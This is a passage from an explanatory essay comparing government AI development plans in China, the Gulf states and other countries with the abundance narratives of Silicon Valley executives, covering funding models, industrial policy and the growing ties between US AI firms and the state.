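# State-led visions of AI prosperity and Silicon Valley's abundance narratives compared

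## What are the two kinds of vision, and can they be compared?

Governments and technology companies have both published accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will make people better off. Two kinds of account dominate. Abundance narratives come mostly from founders, investors and chief executives in and around Silicon Valley, who write that advanced AI will make goods, cures and knowledge plentiful and cheap. State-led prosperity visions come from governments, above all those of China and the Gulf monarchies, which set the purposes of AI themselves and steer firms towards national development goals. Writers of both kinds promise better health, faster science and stronger economies, but they disagree about who should bring this about, how the gains should reach people and which dangers deserve attention.

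Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is a further stage, which Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, described as the point at which AI systems can outperform the smartest humans. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, public services and households, and a country can be good at it without having invented the technology. Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen industries through money, purchases, rules or ownership. Governments are no longer the only ones to use the term, since OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, put it in the title of a policy paper in April 2026.

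### The Silicon Valley essays

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen (2023), is the most combative of the founding texts. It argues that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so only technology can sustain growth for ever. The manifesto wants markets to organise the economy, because buyers and sellers know what people want and no central planner can gather that knowledge. Andreessen measures abundance by falling prices. When a good gets cheaper, everyone who buys it in effect gets a raise, and if intelligence and energy both become nearly free, physical goods should end up as cheap as pencils.

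On the question of who benefits, Andreessen cited the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its economic value and the rest flows to society. Andreessen wrote "QED" after this, but the estimate doesn't settle the question, because a figure for society as a whole doesn't show how the other 98% is divided among its members.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written two short essays in a milder tone. In "The Intelligence Age", published on 23 September 2024, he foresaw "massive prosperity", according to Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024), but admitted that AI's effects would not be entirely positive and that labour markets might suffer. The line that drew most attention, highlighted by Morris (2024) in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, was that superintelligence might arrive within a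 few thousand days. Altman also warned that unless the world builds enough chips and energy supply, AI will stay scarce, countries will fight wars over it, and it will serve mostly the rich.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman described how AI would produce abundance. Researchers already use AI to build better AI, which Altman called a larval form of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI does the research that produces its own successors. Revenue from AI pays for more data centres, and eventually robots build more robots and data centres. Once that production runs itself, the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of electricity. Altman proposed first solving alignment, meaning that AI systems reliably act on what people want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, without concentrating too much of it in any one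 person, company or country. Parts of the argument closely resemble Andreessen's. Both men name intelligence and energy as the two basic resources, describe them as ideas and the means of making them real, and hope for intelligence "too cheap to meter".

Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote the longest and most careful essay of the group, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024. He dislikes the term AGI and instead defined "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asked what such a system could do in five to ten years, using biology as his main example. By his estimate, roughly one major new tool or technique, such as gene editing with CRISPR, appears each year, and these discoveries arguably drive more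 than half of all progress in the field. He thought a much larger supply of talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold. Ten times the normal pace for five to ten years gives 50 to 100 years of progress, which Amodei named the "compressed 21st century". He concluded that this progress could end most infectious disease and most cancer, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years.

This forecast depends almost entirely on the tenfold figure, which Amodei offered as a guess. He didn't guess higher because cells and animals grow at their own speed, clinical trials take time, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. For the same reasons, he was very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year. The essay's vision also covers mental health, poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning.

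Andreessen, Amodei and Altman disagree about the danger of AI. Andreessen called preventing AI that would have saved lives a form of murder. Amodei opened his essay by explaining that he usually talks about risks because they are the only thing standing between humanity and a good future. In January 2026 he published a sequel about what could go wrong. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised it as a warning that government, companies and the public were vastly underestimating the risks. Altman's view is somewhere between the two.

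### The state plans

The founding text of China's vision is *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), issued by the State Council, the country's cabinet. The plan, translated in full in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), set goals in three steps. Chinese AI was to keep pace with the advanced level worldwide by 2020, some of it was to lead by 2025, and China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The targets for the size of the core AI industry rose from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 400 billion in 2025 and more than 1 trillion in 2030. The plan also openly lists weaknesses, including high-end chips and a shortage of top researchers.

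The 2017 plan promised better schooling, medical care and pensions, and a higher quality of life. In the same paragraph, the State Council expected AI to help the authorities "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so keep society stable. The text gives no sign that the drafters saw a tension between welfare and control. One of the plan's four basic principles is "Market-Dominant", which means that companies choose their own technical routes while the government plans, supports and regulates. The plan is therefore state-led in the sense that the state sets the purposes, even though officials do not run the laboratories.

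Eight years later the State Council (2025) issued AI Plus, a policy for using AI in six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It mainly promises that the whole population will share in the benefits of AI and that China will become an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035, and it sets numerical targets for adoption before then. In March 2026 the legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which made AI Plus part of the general programme for 2026 to 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short responses by specialists, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, compared with six in the previous one. The plan also has a section on common prosperity, the Communist Party's term for narrowing gaps in income and opportunity. According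 to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the planners pledged "extraordinary measures" to join the leaders in AI and other technologies.

The Gulf governments are using oil wealth to enter a new industry, while China's planners want to upgrade a manufacturing base they already have. The Gulf states therefore depend much more on foreign chips, models and staff. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister of state for AI in 2017 and committed, in its National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031, to becoming one of the world's leaders in AI by that year. Saudi Arabia launched its National Strategy for Data and AI in 2020 under Vision 2030, its programme to make the economy less dependent on oil. It aimed to be among the top 15 countries in AI by 2030, with about 20,000 trained specialists.

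State-led visions of AI are not confined to authoritarian states, since the governments of India, Japan and South Korea, all democracies, have them too. India's planning body used the slogan "AI for All" in its 2018 strategy, and since 2024 the government has subsidised computing power for start-ups and researchers. Japan passed a law in 2025 to promote AI research and use. The law places light obligations on firms, and Japan aims to become the easiest country in the world in which to develop and apply AI. South Korea's government wants the country to rank among the top three AI powers, and its basic law on AI combines support for industry with safety duties.

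### Visions as sociotechnical imaginaries

Scholars of science and technology have a concept for texts like these, the "sociotechnical imaginary", which Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced in a 2009 study of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes the definition of imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that rest on shared ideas of the social life that science and technology can make possible. A group has to hold the vision, which excludes private hopes, and institutions have to sustain it through budgets, laws or routines, which excludes passing fashions. Calling a vision an imaginary doesn't imply that it is true or false.

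Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach applied the idea to AI in 2022, reading the policy documents of China, the United States, France and Germany as narratives. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary, they found the same plot in all four countries, in which AI is inevitable and disruptive, continues a long history of technical progress, meets a need in society, and has an uncertain future that calls for national leadership. The purpose of that leadership differed with each country's culture, politics and economy. Bareis and Katzenbach also described a lock-in effect, in which a government that has invested because of a promise then needs to earn a return and fulfil the promise. The shared plot weakens any simple contrast between an American story of inevitability and a Chinese story of planning, since both governments told both stories. However, the documents predate ChatGPT, and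 a close reading of them cannot establish what officials then did.

Emmie Hine and Luciano Floridi compared only two countries but used a wider set of texts. For a 2024 article, they studied American documents from the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations and Chinese national and local documents, many of them available only in Chinese, using both close reading and computer analysis of the language. They traced the differences to each country's longer history of thinking about technology and concluded that serious obstacles to cooperation remained, with some room for dialogue. Covering three presidencies is useful because it allows for changes in American policy between administrations.

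Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, argues that the concept applies to firms as well as states, because a chief executive's essay, like a state science policy, establishes a picture of the future and presents one institution as its proper steward. Barkett compared "The Intelligence Age" with "Machines of Loving Grace" line by line and found four moves in both. Each executive denies being a prophet but makes prophecies anyway. Each presents AGI as the next step in human history, although particular firms and investors chose to build it. Each admits risks without changing the forecast, and each makes the company seem indispensable without mentioning its business interests. Barkett reasons that, since the two rivals had good reason to sound different, the resemblance must come at least partly from the position their companies occupy.

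The point about business interests is the strongest of these. Neither essay discusses revenue, investors or competitors. Barkett argues less convincingly that the cautions at the start of Amodei's essay do nothing to narrow the claims that follow. Amodei's list of limiting factors does narrow them, since it is the reason he rejects a century of progress in one year. Two essays are also weak evidence for a structural law, particularly when one of the writers used to work for the other's company.

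Barkett also argues that states must claim authority openly and submit it to democratic challenge, whereas firms escape this test. That is true of France or the United States, but not of China, the Emirates or Saudi Arabia, where voters cannot remove the government that wrote the plan. A Chinese citizen who dislikes AI Plus and an American who dislikes Altman's essay both have few formal ways to object to the text, but the American can at least vote for politicians who would regulate Altman's company.

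### The problem of genre

An executive's essay addresses several audiences. Axios divided Altman's audience into technologists, investors and everyone else. Future employees, voters and legislators also read such essays. Axios noted that OpenAI was then reportedly closing a funding round of about $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion, which gave Altman "plenty of incentive" to describe how valuable AI could become. Amodei himself wrote that companies praising the benefits of AI can come off like propagandists, and that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", an investor's phrase for promoting what one already owns.

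A Chinese plan is addressed first to the officials who must carry it out. The State Council sent the 2017 plan to every provincial government and ministry with a notice telling them to implement it carefully. AI Plus went to the same recipients. It ends by assigning coordination to the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, and requiring every region and department to ensure results. The introduction to EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English version of the plan, describes the plan's function as setting out the state's intentions, identifying priorities for government work and guiding the conduct of everyone else.

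A state plan can oblige officials to act, unlike an essay such as Amodei's, which imagines a lifespan of 150 years. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, recounts how local governments raced to build data centres to meet digitalisation targets, often without regard to demand or grid capacity. The new plan includes measures to rein this in.

But the difference is easy to overstate, since the essays also contain some real strategy. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute observes in the same forum that five-year plans have long been high-level guidance, and Ben Murphy, who manages translations at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that the latest one has many aspirations but few specifics. The plans are also partly meant to persuade. In AI Plus, the State Council ordered "propaganda and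 guidance" to build a social consensus behind the policy.

Differences in genre mainly weaken inferences from what a document leaves out. A plan that tells provincial officials to modernise farms and hospitals has little reason to discuss superintelligence, whatever the leadership thinks about it, just as an essay for a general audience has little reason to discuss procurement rules. A reader who compares "The Gentle Singularity" with AI Plus will find a vast gap between America and China, but some of it exists only because one is a blog post and the other is an administrative order.

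### Companies beside companies, governments beside governments

The remedy is to compare texts of the same kind. The table sorts the main texts by origin and author and lists each group's central promise.

| | Companies and investors | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| American | Essays by Altman, Amodei and Andreessen: cheap intelligence, cures and plentiful goods | AI Action Plan (2025): technological dominance, largely through deregulation |
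| Chinese | Speeches and interviews by the heads of Alibaba and DeepSeek: AGI and, for Alibaba, superintelligence | 2017 plan, AI Plus, 15th Five-Year Plan: national strength and AI in every sector, with shared benefits |
| Gulf | Statements by G42 and Humain: computing power and AI services for home and foreign markets | Emirati and Saudi strategies: growth beyond oil |

Chorzempa compared China's 15th Five-Year Plan with the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy of July 2025, and found "striking similarities". Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed up its development and diffusion, and favour open-source AI despite its safety risks. They differ most over the role of the state. American officials mainly want to remove barriers, while Chinese officials organise chips, computing networks and a national data market.

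Statements from Chinese companies also make the two kinds of vision look more alike. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and superintelligence the eventual goal, much as Altman might have. But Chinese executives speak under different conditions. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology policy who also contributed to the DigiChina forum, notes that the American conversation about AGI largely follows statements from the laboratories, while Chinese officials have given companies cues about what to focus on. A Chinese firm's silence on a subject may therefore reflect official preference more than its own plans.

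In the Gulf, state and company visions are hard to separate. Saudi Arabia's state-owned investment fund set up Humain in 2025. The Emirates' national security adviser, a senior member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family, chairs G42. Neither company can serve as an independent check on its government's promises.

The American row does not represent the West as a whole. Andreessen's optimism is strongly opposed even among American writers. Oldenburg and Papyshev contrast it with the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which puts present harms to marginalised communities first. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of 72 works, treats France within the European Union as a third arrangement beside the American and Chinese ones, in which EU rules, markets and shared infrastructure shape what a national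 government does. The debate Tran follows there is about sovereignty, meaning control over data, computing and suppliers, and about whom that control should serve. One of the reviewed works, by the political economist Daniel Mügge, found that EU arguments for AI sovereignty had generally given more weight to legal independence and competitiveness than to the power of citizens. European governments, like Beijing, want strong domestic AI firms, but they pursue them under a common AI law that has no US federal equivalent.

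## Who is expected to drive progress?

Andreessen wants markets to organise the economy, while China's State Council sends instructions to ministries and provinces. Both expect private engineers to build most of the technology, but they disagree about who should pay for the work and who should decide what it is for. In the Gulf, the ruling families help fund the work and set its goals, and their governments are also among the first customers.

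### Private capital in the United States

In the American account, progress starts with investors. They finance a frontier laboratory (a company that trains the most capable models) long before it makes a profit, because they hope to own part of a very large future market. The laboratory spends much of the money on computing power, trains a model and sells access to it. Competitors release similar models, prices fall, and other companies build the models into their own products. Nobody has to plan which industries will adopt AI, since each buyer decides whether the product is worth its price.

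Alphabet, Google's parent company, carries out all of these steps itself. Advertising profits pay for much of its construction. It designs its own AI chips, trains the Gemini models at its laboratory, Google DeepMind, and sells those models through its search engine, phone software and cloud business. Alphabet's capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, rose from about $52 billion in 2024 to about $91 billion in 2025. In February 2026 the company forecast $175 billion to $185 billion for that year. Its closest rivals spend on a similar scale. The Daily Star's *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* (2025) put average spending by Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft at $94 billion in 2025, or 21% of their sales. For 2026, Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* put the announced AI spending of those three companies and Meta at $650 billion.

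Laboratories without an advertising business have to raise money from outside. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised about $172 billion in the first quarter of 2026, two-thirds of the world's venture funding for AI, according to *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (Lee, 2026).

The market in this account is much less open at the top than Andreessen's manifesto implies. Jernite, Chen and colleagues, in *China's AI Policies*, calculate that the ten largest listed American companies, all technology firms with major stakes in AI, made up 34% of the value of US shares in June 2026. They describe these companies as working "in interdependence with the state rather than at its direction". A few boards decide how much computing power the country builds, and smaller firms compete to find uses for it.

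### From directive to factory in China

A Chinese directive passes through several layers of government before money reaches a company. In AI Plus, the State Council set the general direction and a few headline targets, such as raising the use of new smart devices and AI agents above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Ministries then set goals for their own sectors. In January 2026, the industry ministry and other agencies published a manufacturing plan with targets of three to five general-purpose industrial models, 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects by 2027. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* interprets these numbers as signs of Beijing's priorities, because local officials decide the details.

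Those officials have good reason to respond, because their promotion depends on visible achievements in the fields that Beijing has named. They don't have long to produce them, since they change posts every three to five years (Wang, *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*).

The central government also offers money through the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which two ministries set up in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan. Provinces that want a share usually have to commit their own funds. Government guidance funds, which invest state money in companies in chosen industries, are much larger in total. Wang puts their committed capital at 7.7 trillion yuan by the end of 2024, although that figure includes pledges and infrastructure. A national fund typically invests in regional funds, which invest in smaller funds, and private venture capitalists usually run the smallest ones.

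Cities add subsidies to attract companies from one another. Many issue vouchers that cover 30% to 60% of the cost of renting computing power. Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for a product that manufacturers or heavy industry can use. The difference suggests that local officials think Beijing values industrial uses of AI more than open-source models.

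Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus*, analyse the Chinese state as an investor, a buyer and a regulator of AI companies. As a regulator, it requires many public-facing AI services to register, and the registrations give a rough measure of who provides them. By early 2026 the internet regulator had recorded more than 1,177 generative AI services, nearly 25% of them from state-linked organisations, according to *The AI Race Goes Global*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of a working paper by Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire. This count gives a small city's chatbot the same weight as DeepSeek, so it is a poor measure of influence. The best-known Chinese models come from private companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

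Chen and Rithmire's main case is UBTECH, a private maker of humanoid robots in Shenzhen. In November 2023 the industry ministry published guidelines that named humanoid robots as a potentially disruptive technology. Provinces and cities soon issued plans and set up their own funds. Liuzhou, a city in the southern region of Guangxi with a large car industry, invested 200 million yuan in UBTECH to bring its robots into the local automotive supply chain. UBTECH also received land grants. Its Liuzhou plant reportedly produced its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its 1,000th in December.

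State-linked buyers and investors also helped. Dongfeng Liuzhou Motors, part of a state-owned car group, announced that it would use 20 robots of an earlier model in its factory. In October 2025 UBTECH won a 126 million yuan contract to equip a centre in Guangxi that tests robots and collects data to train them, according to TechNode's *UBTECH's Walker series humanoid robot orders exceed 630 million yuan in 2025* (2025). Two Liuzhou funds later put 360 million yuan into a 660 million yuan fund for robot suppliers, according to Lau, a reporter for the financial site Bamboo Works. UBTECH supplied the rest.

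Liuzhou's funding succeeded by the usual measures of industrial policy. Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026) reports that UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for 820 million yuan. However, MERICS's *UBTech*, a short analysis from a German institute that studies China, puts production that year at only 500. It also cites the company's admission that the Walker S2 is at most half as efficient as a human worker. UBTECH hopes to reach 80% of human efficiency by 2027.

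Few factory managers would buy such a machine for its output alone, although it can work almost around the clock. The Guangxi contract, which made up a fifth of the value of UBTECH's Walker orders so far that year, was meant for gathering data and testing robots. Liuzhou has helped create a manufacturer very quickly, but nobody yet knows how many robots carmakers would buy without public support.

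### One owner in the Gulf

The chain of organisations is much shorter in Abu Dhabi. MGX, an AI investment company, provides capital. G42 develops AI systems and builds data centres through its subsidiary Khazna. Mubadala, one of the emirate's state-owned investment funds, founded MGX with G42 in 2024 and also holds shares in G42. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs both MGX and G42. G42 also has foreign shareholders, including Microsoft, which paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in 2024.

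The largest project is Stargate UAE, a cluster of data centres with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Abu Dhabi's government is also a customer, having set aside 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) to bring AI into all its services between 2025 and 2027 and chosen G42 and Microsoft to supply the cloud system. The ruling family therefore has influence over the investor, the builder and the first big buyer.

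Saudi Arabia has gone further in combining these roles. The state's Public Investment Fund owns most of Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both. Humain works on data centres, Arabic-language models and AI software for ministries and for companies, many of them state-owned.

This arrangement avoids many of the delays of the other two, because a data centre needs the agreement of only a handful of people and the owner can wait decades for a return. In *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce*, Albous, Stephens and Al-Jayyousi (2025) counted 47 publicly announced AI initiatives in the six Gulf monarchies between January 2017 and April 2025. They also built scenarios that combined high or low oil revenue with consistent or fragmented regulation. Fragmented rules could cancel out the advantage of high oil revenue, while shared standards helped to preserve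 progress when oil revenue was low. These results depend on the scenarios' assumptions, but they are a useful caution in a region where money is rarely the first obstacle.

### A public base for private firms

In South Korea and India, the state has a role but directs less than in China and owns less than in the Gulf. South Korea's National Growth Fund, launched in December 2025, is to provide 150 trillion won (roughly $100 billion) over five years, half from government-backed bonds and half from banks and other private investors. The fund lends to and buys shares in companies in AI, chips and other advanced industries. Private lenders share the risk, which should discourage the fund from backing hopeless projects, though they may also expect the government to rescue them.

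India's model is its digital public infrastructure, a set of shared systems that any company can build on. The best known are Aadhaar, a digital identity system covering more than a billion people, and the Unified Payments Interface, which lets customers of any bank pay one another using any approved app. India's subsidised computing power for AI follows the same pattern. Start-ups can use a shared pool of more than 38,000 chips owned by private cloud companies, as well as public datasets and translation tools for Indian languages. But public infrastructure doesn't guarantee an open market. Two private apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, handle more than 80% of transactions on the payment system.

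### How much of the money is public?

Funding broadly fits the usual picture of a private American industry and a more public Chinese one, but public and private funding overlap. The table draws mainly on Lee and on the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Lee |
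| Capital spending by large technology companies, 2025 | $425 billion | $57 billion | Lee |
| The same, forecast for 2026 | $791 billion | $118 billion | Lee |
| Public money for AI | $20.4 billion in federal awards, 2013–24 | $184 billion from guidance funds, 2000–23 | Stanford HAI, Stanford HAI |
| Public or public-private AI supercomputers, 2025 | 41 (all of North America) | 85 | Stanford HAI |

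The United States' 23 to 1 lead in the first row overstates the difference because it leaves out Chinese guidance funds and the money that companies spend on their own data centres. The guidance funds invested a little under $8 billion a year on average, though much of the money probably came late in the period. Doubling that average and adding it to China's private investment would still leave American private investment about ten times larger. The gap in capital spending is smaller, about 7.5 to 1, because companies such as Alibaba pay for data centres out of their own funds. Alibaba's investment rose from 86 billion to 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

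Some Chinese investment that looks private comes indirectly from the state. Foreign investors largely left Chinese venture capital after 2018, and by 2024, Wang reports, state capital supplied 82% of new contributions to venture funds. Estimates of company spending also mix state and private money. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) puts corporate AI investment in 2025 at 490 billion yuan, a figure that combines private firms such as Tencent with three state-owned telecoms operators. American figures aren't purely private either, since MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Dividing Gulf investment into public and private would mean very little.

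China's planned public spending on data centres looks modest beside American company budgets. Bloomberg (2026) reported in June that Beijing was discussing a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on them over five years, mostly through government debt and state funds. That would be $59 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the four highest-spending American companies have announced for 2026. Guizhou province, one of China's main computing hubs, has more than fifty data centres. American Affairs estimates that together they have about a quarter of the AI computing power of a single xAI site in Memphis, Tennessee.

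### How independent are the private firms?

DeepSeek is the strongest counterexample to the view that state planning explains China's success in AI. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export. In a 2024 interview, Liang said that money had never been the problem and that the obstacle was the ban on advanced chips. The company was pursuing AGI, a goal that AI Plus never mentions. No ministry had picked it as a national champion, and its success in January 2025 surprised officials in both Beijing and Washington.

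Public institutions still helped indirectly. Liang and many of the staff studied at Chinese state universities, and DeepSeek developed in Hangzhou, where Zhejiang University supplies much of the technical talent. Since its success, the company has moved closer to official priorities. Liang attended a meeting with Xi Jinping in February 2025. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen, who co-wrote the UBTECH study, notes that DeepSeek's V4 model works best on Huawei chips, in line with the government's campaign for self-reliance. Jernite and colleagues add that state funds now lead some investment rounds in Chinese model developers. State plans played little part in DeepSeek's rise, though they may matter more to its future.

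The Chinese model market is also more crowded than one would expect under central planning. Jernite and colleagues found that 15 organisations in China and 4 in the United States had published a very large open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, since the start of 2025. The count excludes closed models, which most leading American laboratories build, so it can't show which country has more capable developers. But it suggests that Chinese officials have so far let many companies compete.

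American companies depend on decades of public research. In the 1960s the Defense Department's research agency paid for the first large AI laboratories, at universities such as MIT and Stanford. A National Science Foundation programme supported the graduate research that led to Google's search engine. Federal grants also helped Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton develop reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward that laboratories now use to improve models' reasoning. Jernite and colleagues cite a newer example, Direct Preference Optimization, a simpler way of training models on human preferences that came from Stanford researchers.

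Company laboratories also made essential discoveries. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. But the federal budget is a poor measure of how much the industry has benefited from government support. Of the $20.4 billion in the table, $15.9 billion went to grants, mostly through the National Science Foundation and the health department. These grants pay for ideas and trained people, which any company can use without buying them. The federal government has recently begun to take stakes in companies, but its older contribution was to research that no single investor could have profited from.

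### Who stops a bad investment?

Each arrangement has produced impressive results but also wastes money. They differ mainly in who pays for the mistakes and who can stop them.

The best argument for private capital is that investors can commit enormous sums quickly and lose their own money if they are wrong. Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026), a Chinese defence of the American boom, argues that companies normally invest too little in AI because much of the benefit goes to others, and that a stock market bubble makes up the shortfall. It argues that China, which has no such bubble, should use state finance and accept some waste to avoid falling behind.

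That argument works only if investors bear most of the losses. Lee warns that, without enough revenue, the data centres could leave their owners with debt and idle equipment. Brookings is also concerned that data-centre construction has raised energy prices and masked weaknesses elsewhere in the economy. If so, people who never invested would bear part of the cost. Private investors also can't build a national electricity grid alone, and American Affairs notes that permits and grid connections in the United States can take up to a decade.

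The evidence for Chinese state funding of AI is better than the policy's reputation suggests. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared government and private venture funds in China. Government funds invested in more parts of the country and in firms with weaker early signs of quality, yet those firms grew faster. Among AI firms with both kinds of investor, 71% received government money first, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the same research. Officials may be good at finding neglected companies, but firms with state backing may also win public contracts, which would raise their growth even if officials had not chosen well. The summary concludes that it is unclear whether the returns justify the cost.

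The known failures come mostly from local governments copying one another. Wang reports that companies and local governments proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024. Many centres have since stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, and developers have dropped more than 100 projects. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. A national fund may have a horizon of 15 to 20 years, but officials and private fund managers further down the chain of funds want results in three to five. Deal terms are also poorly suited to encouraging risky research. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals let investors demand their money back if the company misses a target, and in about two-thirds of those cases the founder is personally liable.

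Wang nevertheless defends the system as a way to build an industry, if not to earn a return. Price wars among near-identical models cut the cost of using them by more than 90%, which ruined investors but helped the government increase adoption. Electric vehicles followed a similar course. About 400 of 500 new ventures closed, but BYD survived and overtook Tesla in battery-electric sales in 2025. However, carmakers had a proven product to make cheaper, whereas UBTECH still has to make its robots as useful as the workers beside them.

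Chinese officials can let waste continue for a long time because falling profits don't force them to stop. Chen expects any correction to come from a political signal from the top leadership, and thinks outsiders will struggle to predict its timing. In the United States, lenders and shareholders can withdraw their money sooner, though they tend to do so all at once.

The Gulf has the fewest people who can turn down an AI project. G42's sales to Abu Dhabi's government are weak evidence of the quality of its products, because the buyer and the seller answer to the same family. Foreign customers are a better test, since OpenAI can take its work to another country if Abu Dhabi's data centres prove too slow or too expensive. The emirate also needs American permission to import advanced chips, however much oil money it has.

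## Is Silicon Valley moving towards partnership with the state?

When Andreessen published his manifesto in October 2023, he wanted the state to stay out of the way. The American government decides which chips Abu Dhabi may import, and since 2025 it has also become much more involved with AI companies at home. These companies now supply models for classified military networks, and at least one has reportedly offered the government shares.

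The industry was never as hostile to government as the manifesto was. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Two months later seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised President Biden that outside experts would test their models before release. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

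The next two policy decisions favoured Andreessen's side. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2024 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing before release. The governor vetoed the bill. Donald Trump then revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

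### Joint projects in 2025

The day after his inauguration, Trump hosted the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle at the White House, where they announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Trump said he would use emergency powers to help the companies get electricity faster, and in return he could announce a huge investment and a promised 100,000 jobs. The US government put in no money and took no share in the project, but a foreign state did have a share through Abu Dhabi's MGX, the fourth initial investor.

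Stargate UAE followed in May 2025, during Trump's visit to the Gulf. Washington had restricted exports of advanced chips to the region, partly for fear they would end up in China. Trump's officials now agreed to let the Emirates import large numbers of them. In exchange, the Emirates promised to guard the chips against diversion and to finance data centres in the United States at least as powerful as those in the Emirates. OpenAI gained a large site abroad at someone else's expense. American officials also kept their leverage, because each shipment needs a licence. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's newest processors.

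In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration offered to help the whole industry by removing regulatory barriers, speeding up permits for data centres, discouraging states from passing their own AI laws and buying more AI itself, especially for the military. In return, it wanted "global dominance", which officials expected to come from the wide adoption of American technology.

Until August 2025 the government had given permissions and asked for investment, but that month it began to ask for money and ownership. The chipmaker Intel was still owed most of a grant from the Biden administration. Trump's officials paid out about $8.9 billion in grants but took roughly 10% of the company in exchange. The same month, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences, and Trump later set the share at 25% for a more powerful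 chip. These sales are hard to reconcile with the view that America must deny China advanced computing whatever the consequences.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is closer to traditional science policy. *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs* (Beaumont, 2025) describes it as an effort to turn government data into discoveries with the help of technology companies and universities. The Energy Department and its national laboratories contribute supercomputers and scientific datasets. According to BusinessWorld's *Trump aims to boost AI innovation, build platform to harness government data*, the mission aims to train scientific models on that data and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The government hopes for faster science, and the companies get access to data and scientists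 they couldn't easily find elsewhere. This project resembles AI Plus more than any other American project does, because officials chose the purpose and then invited companies to serve it.

### Oversight by agreement in 2026

The military became a bigger customer of AI companies in 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that in May the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. The agreements give the companies a large, reliable buyer and let the armed forces use commercial models instead of building their own.

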